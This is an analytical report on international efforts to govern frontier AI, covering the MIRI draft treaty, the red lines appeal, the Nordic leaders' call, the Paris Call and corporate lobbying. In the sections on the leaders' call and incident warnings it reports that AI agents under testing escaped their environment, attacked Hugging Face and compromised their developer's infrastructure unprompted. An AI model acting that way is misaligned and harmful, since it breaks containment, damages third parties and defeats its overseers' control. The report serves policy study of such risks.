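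A commentary after each article describes precedents, including International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections and the warhead limits in the American–Soviet START treaty. A foreign ministry could borrow a single element, such as chip tracking, without endorsing the ban. Scher and colleagues make this easier by describing a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. They also want a text ready in case leaders suddenly decide to act. The Seoul commitments are evidence for this approach, since METR's proposal was available when the British government went looking for one.

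No government is known to have sponsored the MIRI draft. The obvious sponsors, the United States and China, would have to stop work that both consider vital to their economies and armed forces. A smaller country could circulate the text at the UN, but it could not bring in the two members the agreement needs, and it would be promoting an agreement that other governments would run. The earlier version had a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The November draft starts with only two. That reflects the distribution of power more realistically, but it gives other countries less reason to sponsor the draft.

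Detail also creates opponents. The earlier version would deny countries outside the treaty any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and would commit members to help prevent those countries from developing it. Any foreign ministry could find something to reject in those provisions, even if it agreed with the aim. The drafters said they were not well-versed in international law. They offered the text as an illustration and expected governments to divide its contents among several treaties.

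### The model nuclear weapons convention

The precedents in MIRI's commentary are mostly treaties that governments wrote. The model nuclear weapons convention of 1997 is a closer precedent for an outsider's draft. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Lawyers, scientists and doctors from several NGOs then drafted the convention to show what such negotiations could produce. It would have banned nuclear weapons and required states to eliminate them in five phases, with an international agency verifying each one.

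Costa Rica submitted the model to the United Nations in November 1997, which circulated it to all members as an official document. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version ten years later. Neither step started negotiations, but circulation gave governments and officials a text to cite. In 2008 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, called it "a good starting point". The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons also called for a convention of this kind when it began in 2007.

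The nuclear-armed states would not negotiate one, so over the next few years the campaign and sympathetic governments turned to a simpler idea, a ban that other countries could adopt without those states. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a conference chaired by Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez.

The treaty shares core prohibitions with the model, including bans on developing, testing, stockpiling, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence of copying, because the conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain many of the same verbs. The most laborious part of the model, the phases of elimination and the agency to verify them, is largely absent from the treaty. The treaty instead requires its members to designate an authority to verify disarmament if a nuclear-armed state joins. So the model probably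 helped keep the goal on the UN's agenda for twenty years, but it had much less effect on the text that states adopted.

That history is discouraging for MIRI. Opponents of nuclear weapons could settle for a treaty without the main powers, as opponents of landmines had done, because they hoped it would stigmatise the weapons and pressure the states that kept them. MIRI can't simplify its proposal in the same way, because a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave the leading developers free to build it, and by MIRI's own reasoning one superintelligence anywhere is enough for a catastrophe.

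### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the red lines appeal, according to Fast Company (2025). They released it in September 2025 as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, where Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced it.

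Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that more than 200 people signed the call for red lines, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed. Some senior staff at these companies evidently wanted binding limits, but their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

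The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opens by warning of dangers including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and systematic human-rights violations. It also warns that people may soon struggle to exert "meaningful human control", the phrase that Article 36 introduced into the debate on autonomous weapons. The signatories asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. They wanted it to build on existing international frameworks and enforce companies' existing voluntary promises, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

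The organisers suggested bans, such as one on AI control of nuclear weapons, but did not say exactly what governments should prohibit. They insisted on a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee the agreement. Gizmodo mocked the appeal for leaving the difficult part to governments.

The criticism is fair, but the vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. An economist worried about unemployment and a computer scientist worried about extinction can both endorse red lines in general, but would have argued for months over a limit of 10²⁴ operations. However, the vagueness also left a sympathetic government with no article to propose as an amendment. It would have had to choose the prohibitions, define them and work out how to check compliance before trying to persuade anyone else.

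The deadline was also very ambitious, giving governments about fifteen months, far less time than the Council of Europe needed for its AI convention.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the call and launched it on 21 September 2026, at the start of that year's gathering of leaders at the UN. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries the day after the launch.

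The first supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The leaders asked companies for safety protocols and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to consider a new international institution.

| | Red lines appeal, September 2025 | MIRI draft, November 2025 | Leaders' call, September 2026 |
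|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | A "clear list", which governments would write | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | None |
| Human control | Warns that "meaningful human control" will become difficult | Halt development until researchers can make superintelligence safe | AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control" |
| Verification | Robust and open to audit | Tracking of chips, inspections, intelligence | Independent evaluation of models; a future institution could "enable verification" |
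| Institution | An independent body to oversee the agreement | An Executive Council that begins with the United States and China | "Explore creating" one |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None, but the text should be ready | None |

The leaders' call is the weakest of the three texts. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, described the measures as binding, and the leaders do ask for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". But they ask companies for it, and only governments can make testing mandatory for every company. The leaders did not promise to pass a law requiring it.

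The leaders also use thresholds differently from MIRI. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a Norwegian report, includes a news agency summary in which the new institution would call in states that cross the agreed limits. In the English text, the institution would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A developer could therefore build a model above a threshold without breaking any rule, and governments would then meet to discuss it.

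The call also contains no specific measure on containment, although one of the incidents that prompted it was a containment failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Testing models before release would not have prevented this attack, which happened during testing. Shared incident reports would have helped other governments learn of it. MIRI's draft would have addressed the problem earlier by preventing companies from training such capable models.

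### What influenced the leaders

There is good evidence that warnings from AI companies prompted Støre to act. On 16 September, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quoted him as saying that three heads of the largest American AI companies were now warning about developments in their own firms. He said he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about how to respond. He added that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. At the launch, he again presented the initiative as a response to AI companies' concerns, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

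Staff and researchers contributed to the alarm. Earlier that month, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 percent. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow down. The Finnish president's announcement of the call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), mentions recent warnings from researchers, other experts and company heads.

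These statements document influence on the decision to act, but not where the wording came from. In them, neither Støre nor Stubb named the red lines appeal or the MIRI draft, and the call mentions only unnamed "recently launched initiatives".

The red lines appeal could plausibly have influenced the leaders' call, but its influence is undocumented. Its request for verification and an independent body resembles the third part of the call, and its organisers had spent a year promoting the idea around the UN. But the leaders could have found the same ideas in many other places. Gizmodo reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog. Støre compared the proposed institution with the IAEA, as others have in AI debates for years. Governments had discussed common thresholds at Seoul and incident reports in Geneva. The leaders' call also lacks the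 appeal's central request, a list of prohibitions.

No documentation links the MIRI draft to the leaders' call, and the two have little in common. The leaders asked for no ban on training or research, and they accepted the company heads' warning but not their request for a slower pace. Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that lets people keep control, but the call does not request this. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, Stubb described the choice as one between competing, cooperating and slowing development, and preferred cooperation.

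Someone may still have sent the organisers' papers to an official in Oslo or Helsinki. Such private contacts are common, and officials rarely mention them in press releases. Drafts of the call, or emails between the two governments and the organisers, would be much better evidence than similar wording.

### After the call

Stubb and Støre left open where governments should take the proposal next. Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but did not want anyone to reject the idea merely because the UN would run it. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take it up, because both are more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which drew on reporting by Politico. Either approach would need the support of governments that had not signed. When an interviewer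 asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal could change, he conceded the point but said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic means they had.

AlgorithmWatch criticised the pursuit of an international agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating one would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with large fines or prison sentences for executives. This would be faster for companies within EU or US jurisdiction, but it would do less to restrain developers in countries with weak laws. Most existing laws also punish harm after it has happened, which is little help against the catastrophe that MIRI fears.

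The organisers of the red lines appeal have since made a more specific proposal. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings for diplomats and researchers, in issuing the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026). It urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. A government could turn this into a treaty article more easily than a general request for red lines, although it would still have to define how much AI help in developing new systems is too much. In November, CeSIA also complained that the Paris Call, which several leading developers signed, was too weak to be effective, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

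Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published another open letter on 13 October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. This is close to the measure missing from the leaders' call. But a few days earlier the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, even though the Commission's president had signed the call for a possible new institution.

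The red lines appeal had asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by late November. The United States and China had promised further talks on AI safety shortly before the leaders issued their call. Neither country had publicly adopted the red lines appeal or the MIRI draft as a basis for those talks.

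## The G7 meeting in Evian and the Paris Call

On 17 June 2026 the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders in Evian, France. Some of them joined heads of government again on 9 November, in Paris or by video. This time six governments and ten companies signed the same declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In Seoul the companies had signed a separate text, and in Strasbourg only governments could decide on the wording.

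A joint text lets a government announce a company's promise without passing a law, but it is much less useful to anyone the host doesn't invite.

### The offer in Evian

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Salesforce and several start-ups, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. In the Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the most specific offer. Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that they should avoid having different rules in each country. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede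 your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

Common standards would let governments compare their test results and spare developers from preparing for different tests of the same risk. Without them, one government might test whether a model can help with a biological weapon by asking it exam questions, while another watches novices use the model in a laboratory. But a body led by the United States and limited to democracies would leave out China, where several of the leading developers are based.

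The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, and two weeks later Wheeler was still urging them to accept the offer. The declaration on children's safety online came closest to Amodei's request. In it, the leaders promised to move from separate national rules towards a compatible framework among advanced economies. They also called for safety by design, age-appropriate AI systems, and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

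Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 had written its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. An update to the process's reporting framework had come out a month earlier. When the executives offered to help create a standard for developers, the G7 already had one, and a way for developers to report on it.

Wheeler wanted the leaders to accept the offer with two changes: governments and civil society would help write the standards, and the standards would be enforceable. Otherwise, he argued, the companies would get uniform technical rules and governments would merely appear to be acting. He also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, including access to computing power.

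Wheeler takes his examples from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which makes foreign banks wary of it. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Central bankers from a slightly larger group of countries founded the committee in 1974, not the G7 after the 2008 crisis as Wheeler says, but his point about enforcement still holds.

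Most countries had a banking regulator before the Basel rules, so regulators could apply a new standard almost as soon as governments agreed on it, but few countries have an authority that supervises frontier AI developers. Wheeler's proposals on competition would also make agreement harder, because they would cost the leading companies more than a shared testing method would.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, may have had a similar model in mind. He used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In September he talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

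### "Pacing the Frontier" and Washington's response

In July 2026, people who work at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort. The letter appealed to Washington more directly than anything the company heads had proposed at lunch, except Hassabis's standards body.

The United States had already chosen a national approach. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also invited developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to such models before release, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the only stated purpose of this access is to decide whether a model is covered.

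About a week after the letter, the White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. It did not plan to publish the details, and safety advocates objected to the secrecy. Semafor's columnist replied that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. In his view, the framework's real use is to give the government early notice of new capabilities, including some it may want for offensive cyber operations.

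That is probably a fair account of what the government wants. It also explains why the framework doesn't replace the international effort the employees requested, since other governments can't adopt a test they aren't allowed to see.

In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly more bluntly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Around the same time, his government promised China further talks on AI safety. That promise is the closest thing to a positive response, but it involves only two governments and does not commit either to any limits.

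At least one employer did use the employees' phrase. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from before the Paris meeting, lists "pacing the frontier" as one of three goals. OpenAI describes it as a combination of collective action among developers and government measures that change incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international cooperation. The company promised concrete proposals "soon". It may have taken the phrase from the letter, though the idea of a slower pace was already common in the industry by then.

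### Who signed in Paris

Macron's meeting took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About fifty people took part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's communiqué, lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Other participants included US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, representatives of the UN, the OECD and civil society, executives from seven companies, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio.

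Press counts of the signatories differ, partly because some reports mix them up with the participants. The Canadian prime minister's office issued a list, which appears in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026):

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
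- **Other organisations:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

LawZero is Bengio's research organisation, and Ifri is a French foreign-policy think tank. Stanciuc lists the same six governments and ten companies. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, includes Japan among the endorsers, probably by mistake. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part and called for more exchanges on risk assessment, while stressing that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

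The table compares the main participants in the two meetings.

| | Evian, June | Paris, November | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom, Japan, United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
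| Microsoft | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Not listed | No |

Only two of the G7 countries signed. Google did not sign, although the head of its AI laboratory had proposed an international standards body in June. Neither China nor any Chinese developer signed. Several of the companies that signed have little to do with the dangers the text describes. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters. The promises on frontier models matter mainly for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and perhaps Mistral.

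Bessent's presence makes sense because Trump's executive order made the Treasury one of the lead agencies for access to new models. He could therefore discuss testing with other governments without committing the United States to a common framework.

The French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to combine commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response. Macron had used the same format at the same forum in 2018, when he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which states, companies and civil society groups could all sign. The United States did not join under the first Trump administration but did in 2021 under President Biden.

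Members of that initiative had also started working on AI. In the Paris Peace Forum's *Forging global cooperation on AI risks* (2025), a report for the February 2025 summit, they drew on two decades of cyber policy for ideas about governing the malicious use of AI. The new Call has the same host and mix of signatories as the older one, and a similar name, so French officials very likely had the older one in mind. It isn't clear who drafted the new text or how much the companies changed it.

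### Common evaluation

The first of the three commitments in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a promise by policymakers, researchers and developers to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". Common technical standards and testing methods would support this framework and keep pace with the models. The signatories would build on existing arrangements, including an international network of government institutes that test AI.

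ABC Color reports that they would pay special attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. The priorities reported from Paris don't include harmful manipulation, the fourth risk in the EU's code, although civil society coalitions had asked in Geneva for a ban on manipulative design. So the Paris text is again closer to the concerns of researchers who study catastrophic risk than to those of rights groups.

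The most practical new element is a public repository, where signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. At present each developer reports its own tests in its own way, so one company's document may give a percentage score and another's a sentence about "limited" risk. Global News thinks a standard format could clarify the cryptic warnings that companies often give about their own models. The repository's value will depend on who decides what counts as sensitive. Outsiders most need to compare results on biological weapons, for instance, but developers also have the best reasons to withhold them.

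Several earlier proposals resemble this commitment, so nobody can credit it to a single source. Hassabis had asked for standards, and Costa Rica had asked in Geneva for comparable risk classifications. OpenAI had called in its policy paper for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had proposed standard terminology, national regulators and risk thresholds that would be the same worldwide in its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, written for the February 2025 meeting. The Paris signatories took up the idea of common methods but left out the thresholds.

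### What developers and governments each promised

In the second commitment, each signatory accepts responsibilities that depend on its role. Developers of advanced models promise to:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- help qualified independent experts evaluate the models
- set up mechanisms for shutting the models down
- strengthen their internal oversight

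The first promise dates back to at least July 2023, when leading American developers told the Biden administration that they would report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The second is weaker than the rule on external testing in the EU's code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed that code, so the promise adds no new obligation for them in Europe. It could still help outside evaluators in countries that have no such rule.

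Shutdown mechanisms are a more recent demand. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, co-sponsored the bill, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI had opposed it, arguing mainly that Congress should make such rules. Two years later, the company accepted a similar measure in a text that carries no penalties.

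A developer that can shut down a model in ten minutes may still wait for days if it hasn't decided beforehand what would justify a shutdown. Under the Seoul commitments, each company at least promised to stop if its own threshold was crossed. The Paris Call refers to those commitments in its preamble but, according to press accounts, does not specify when a developer must shut a model down.

Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. If an AI agent developed in the United States and used by a Norwegian firm broke into a Dutch hospital's computers, the hospital would want to know which company has to pay and which country's courts can order it to. The signatories also want to give companies legal certainty, which could mean a clear duty to compensate victims or a clear limit on that duty. Lawmakers have already found this hard. The European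 Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw it.

### Incident warnings and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to share information and improve early warning of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and losses of control. The aim, as quoted in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, is "to prevent cascading systemic risks and to formulate collective responses to emerging threats". The signatories will also study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

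Two of them recently experienced such an incident. OpenAI says it was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July with reduced safeguards to test their full cyber abilities. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

Under a good warning system, a developer in that position would know whom to contact, how quickly, and what to disclose about an unreleased model. The signatories have promised to improve notification but have left these details for later. Meanwhile, governments are building separate channels. Trump's order directed the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, while Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). A small country outside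 these arrangements would have the most to gain from the mechanism the signatories have agreed to study.

The general idea of incident reporting is hard to trace to one source, because it had already appeared in the September leaders' call, Costa Rica's list and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's paper is more informative because it asked for legal requirements. The company wrote that governments "should require" developers, the firms that run their models, and users to secure the systems they control, but the Call it signed in Paris requires nothing. The governments may be more responsible for that difference than OpenAI, since a company can't impose a legal requirement on itself or its rivals.

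Governments also plan secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A fairly clear forerunner is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

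The Call partly addresses this complaint, because "systemic risks" can include dangers that break no law. But the employees made their demands to the companies, and the reported promise comes from governments. A confidential channel also protects employees less once their employer works out who spoke and dismisses them for a supposedly unrelated reason, unless the country's law also forbids retaliation. Most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, whose government did not sign.

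### The case against the Call and the case for it

CeSIA, the French safety centre that helped organise the red lines appeal, said the Call is weak. Stanciuc said one of its main gaps is the lack of shared limits on risk. Suppose the new repository shows that half the novices in a trial completed a difficult step in making a pathogen with a model's help. Governments and the public would know the figure, but the signatories would not have agreed on whether it was too high, and the developer could still release the model.

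One defence is that governments need a common, reliable way to measure the risk before they can set a limit. This is partly right, because a threshold that each company tests differently would not really be shared. However, the Centre for Future Generations had suggested interim thresholds, which governments could have revised as the tests improved. Shared thresholds were also not a new idea by November 2026, since 27 countries had promised in Seoul to work on them.

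Some researchers and campaigners disagreed with CeSIA. SaferAI signed the Call even though its researchers had found that company safety frameworks contained few firm commitments. AI Safety Connect also signed, less than two months after joining CeSIA in asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Both groups may have expected signatories to have more say than critics over the common framework. That expectation is reasonable, since the Call mentions researchers among those who will establish the framework. But a signatory that later finds it too weak will already have lent it some credibility.

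The other common objection is that nobody can enforce the text. Libnanews noted that the communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work", because such promises hadn't worked before.

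OpenAI had taken the opposite view in its policy paper, arguing that governments should establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen the rules as they learn, rather than wait for perfect ones. Macron similarly presented the commitments as a way to guarantee safety through everyone's participation.

The record since Seoul partly supports each side. California turned the promise to publish a safety framework into law, as OpenAI's argument would predict, but several developers weakened their pledges to pause once competition made those pledges inconvenient. The governments that signed in Paris could pass their own laws, and three (France, Finland and the Netherlands) already apply the EU's AI Act. But they can't make Google or Meta join, or regulate an American laboratory's internal tests from abroad.

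It is also unclear how strict these governments want to be. In the weeks before it signed, Canada announced a 1.6 billion dollar investment in Cohere, another signatory. It had also promised 150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI. France has treated Mistral as a national champion since the dispute over the AI Act. A government that invests in a company can still hold it to its promises, but it will be less eager to do so when strict enforcement would reduce the value of its investment.

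### After the meeting

The Call remains open to new signatories. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the common framework or the repository, though four weeks is a short time to produce either. France will also lose its most useful platform when the G7 presidency passes to the United States in 2027.

Britain is the country most likely to take up the subject next. According to the official readout of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He wants to use that year to advance international standards. The readout does not mention the declaration that other participants signed.

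On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced models and share good practice in testing them, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The ministers also want to make different countries' AI rules more compatible. Norway had signed the Paris Call three days earlier, but the two governments did not list it among their areas of cooperation. Britain could probably support much of the Call's content through agreements like this one without signing it. The G20 will be harder to persuade than the Paris meeting, because its members include the United States, China and Russia, and it normally issues its leaders' declarations by consensus.

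## How lobbying power affects which proposals succeed

The cases suggest that money only partly explains which proposals reach a final text. AI companies can spend far more than most of the groups that campaign for stricter rules, but Google could not keep a stricter tier for advanced models out of the EU's AI Act, and the Seoul commitments adopted METR's central idea.

### Six kinds of power

| Kind of power | What it allows | Who usually has more |
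|---|---|---|
| Money | Paying for lobbyists, travel, research and advertising | Companies |
| Staff | Attending every meeting and answering every draft | Companies |
| Technical information | Telling officials what models can do and what a rule would cost | Developers and a few testing groups |
| Access | Putting wording in front of the people who draft | Depends on the forum |
| Control of the systems | Deciding what outsiders can test, or whether to follow a voluntary text | Developers |
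| Public support | Making it costly for politicians to ignore a proposal | Often campaigners |

Money can buy some of the other sources of lobbying power, especially staff. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in Washington in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, as Munis reports in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026).

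For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked experts to rate their trust in the groups involved in AI governance. The experts trusted companies least, mainly because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency. They trusted academics and civil society most but thought that both lacked the power to shape outcomes.

A developer can gain influence from its control of a system without lobbying anyone. The UN's scientific panel, for instance, depends on what developers and outside testers choose to publish. But a strong government can put pressure on a developer. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the Trump administration objected to the limits the company had placed on the use of its AI. Daugirdas cites this as evidence that states are still in charge. The case is weaker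 evidence about most other countries, which don't have that kind of power over a leading developer.

### What companies spend in Brussels and Washington

Organisations that lobby the EU's institutions estimate their yearly spending in a public register. The digital industry's total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2025 figure covers 733 organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025).

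LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) has newer data from May 2026, but counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million. The 23 largest in the technology sector together declared €73 million, 58 percent more than in 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These sums also cover lobbying on app stores, social media and data protection, so we can't tell from these totals how much was spent on AI.

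In Washington, companies report their federal lobbying every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Anthropic had spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025.

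*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million. The declarations that Infobae lists add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but these would make the companies hard to compare and wouldn't change the sum of their declarations. The trend is clearer than the total, since POGO found that the three companies spent 61 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025.

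| | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU register | Each organisation's own estimate of what it spends on lobbying EU institutions | Lobbying of national governments; a separate figure for AI |
| US federal filings | Quarterly spending, topics and the public bodies contacted | Lobbying of state governments; campaign donations; the exact wording requested |

The EU lobbying register and US lobbying disclosures both leave out important activity. France and Germany nearly kept binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, and much of the lobbying behind their position took place in Paris and Berlin, outside the EU register. Munis reports that AI companies and their backers had put almost $200 million into US political groups for the 2026 elections, many times what they declared as lobbying. LobbyControl reports that officials rarely check the figures in the EU register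 and that at least 16 of the 189 largest corporate entries look implausibly high. Neither disclosure system covers lobbying in Strasbourg or Geneva.

These analyses don't add up what civil society spends, and its budgets vary enormously. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation in 2021 that was worth about $665 million on paper, while many digital-rights groups can spare only one or two people for AI. Some counts of people and meetings give a better comparison:

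- Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024).
- NGOs had 16 percent of the meetings with the staff of EU commissioners in 2025, and companies and business associations had 69 percent.
- At five workshops that the European Commission held before it proposed changes to its digital laws in November 2025, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

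The last two come from LobbyControl, which campaigns for limits on corporate lobbying.

### Three ways to measure influence

None of these figures shows that lobbying changed a text. One way to find out whether it did is to trace the decision step by step, which political scientists call process tracing. If an NGO says it got a duty to report incidents into a treaty, a researcher would look for the NGO's dated proposal, evidence that a delegation received it, the delegation's amendment, and the drafts from before and after the amendment. Interviews with officials help, although officials forget details and may give too much credit to groups they work with.

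The researcher should also look for evidence against the claim. For example, an earlier draft may already have contained the idea, as happened with impact assessments in the Council of Europe's convention. Process tracing gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but it takes a long time and often fails because nobody recorded a crucial conversation.

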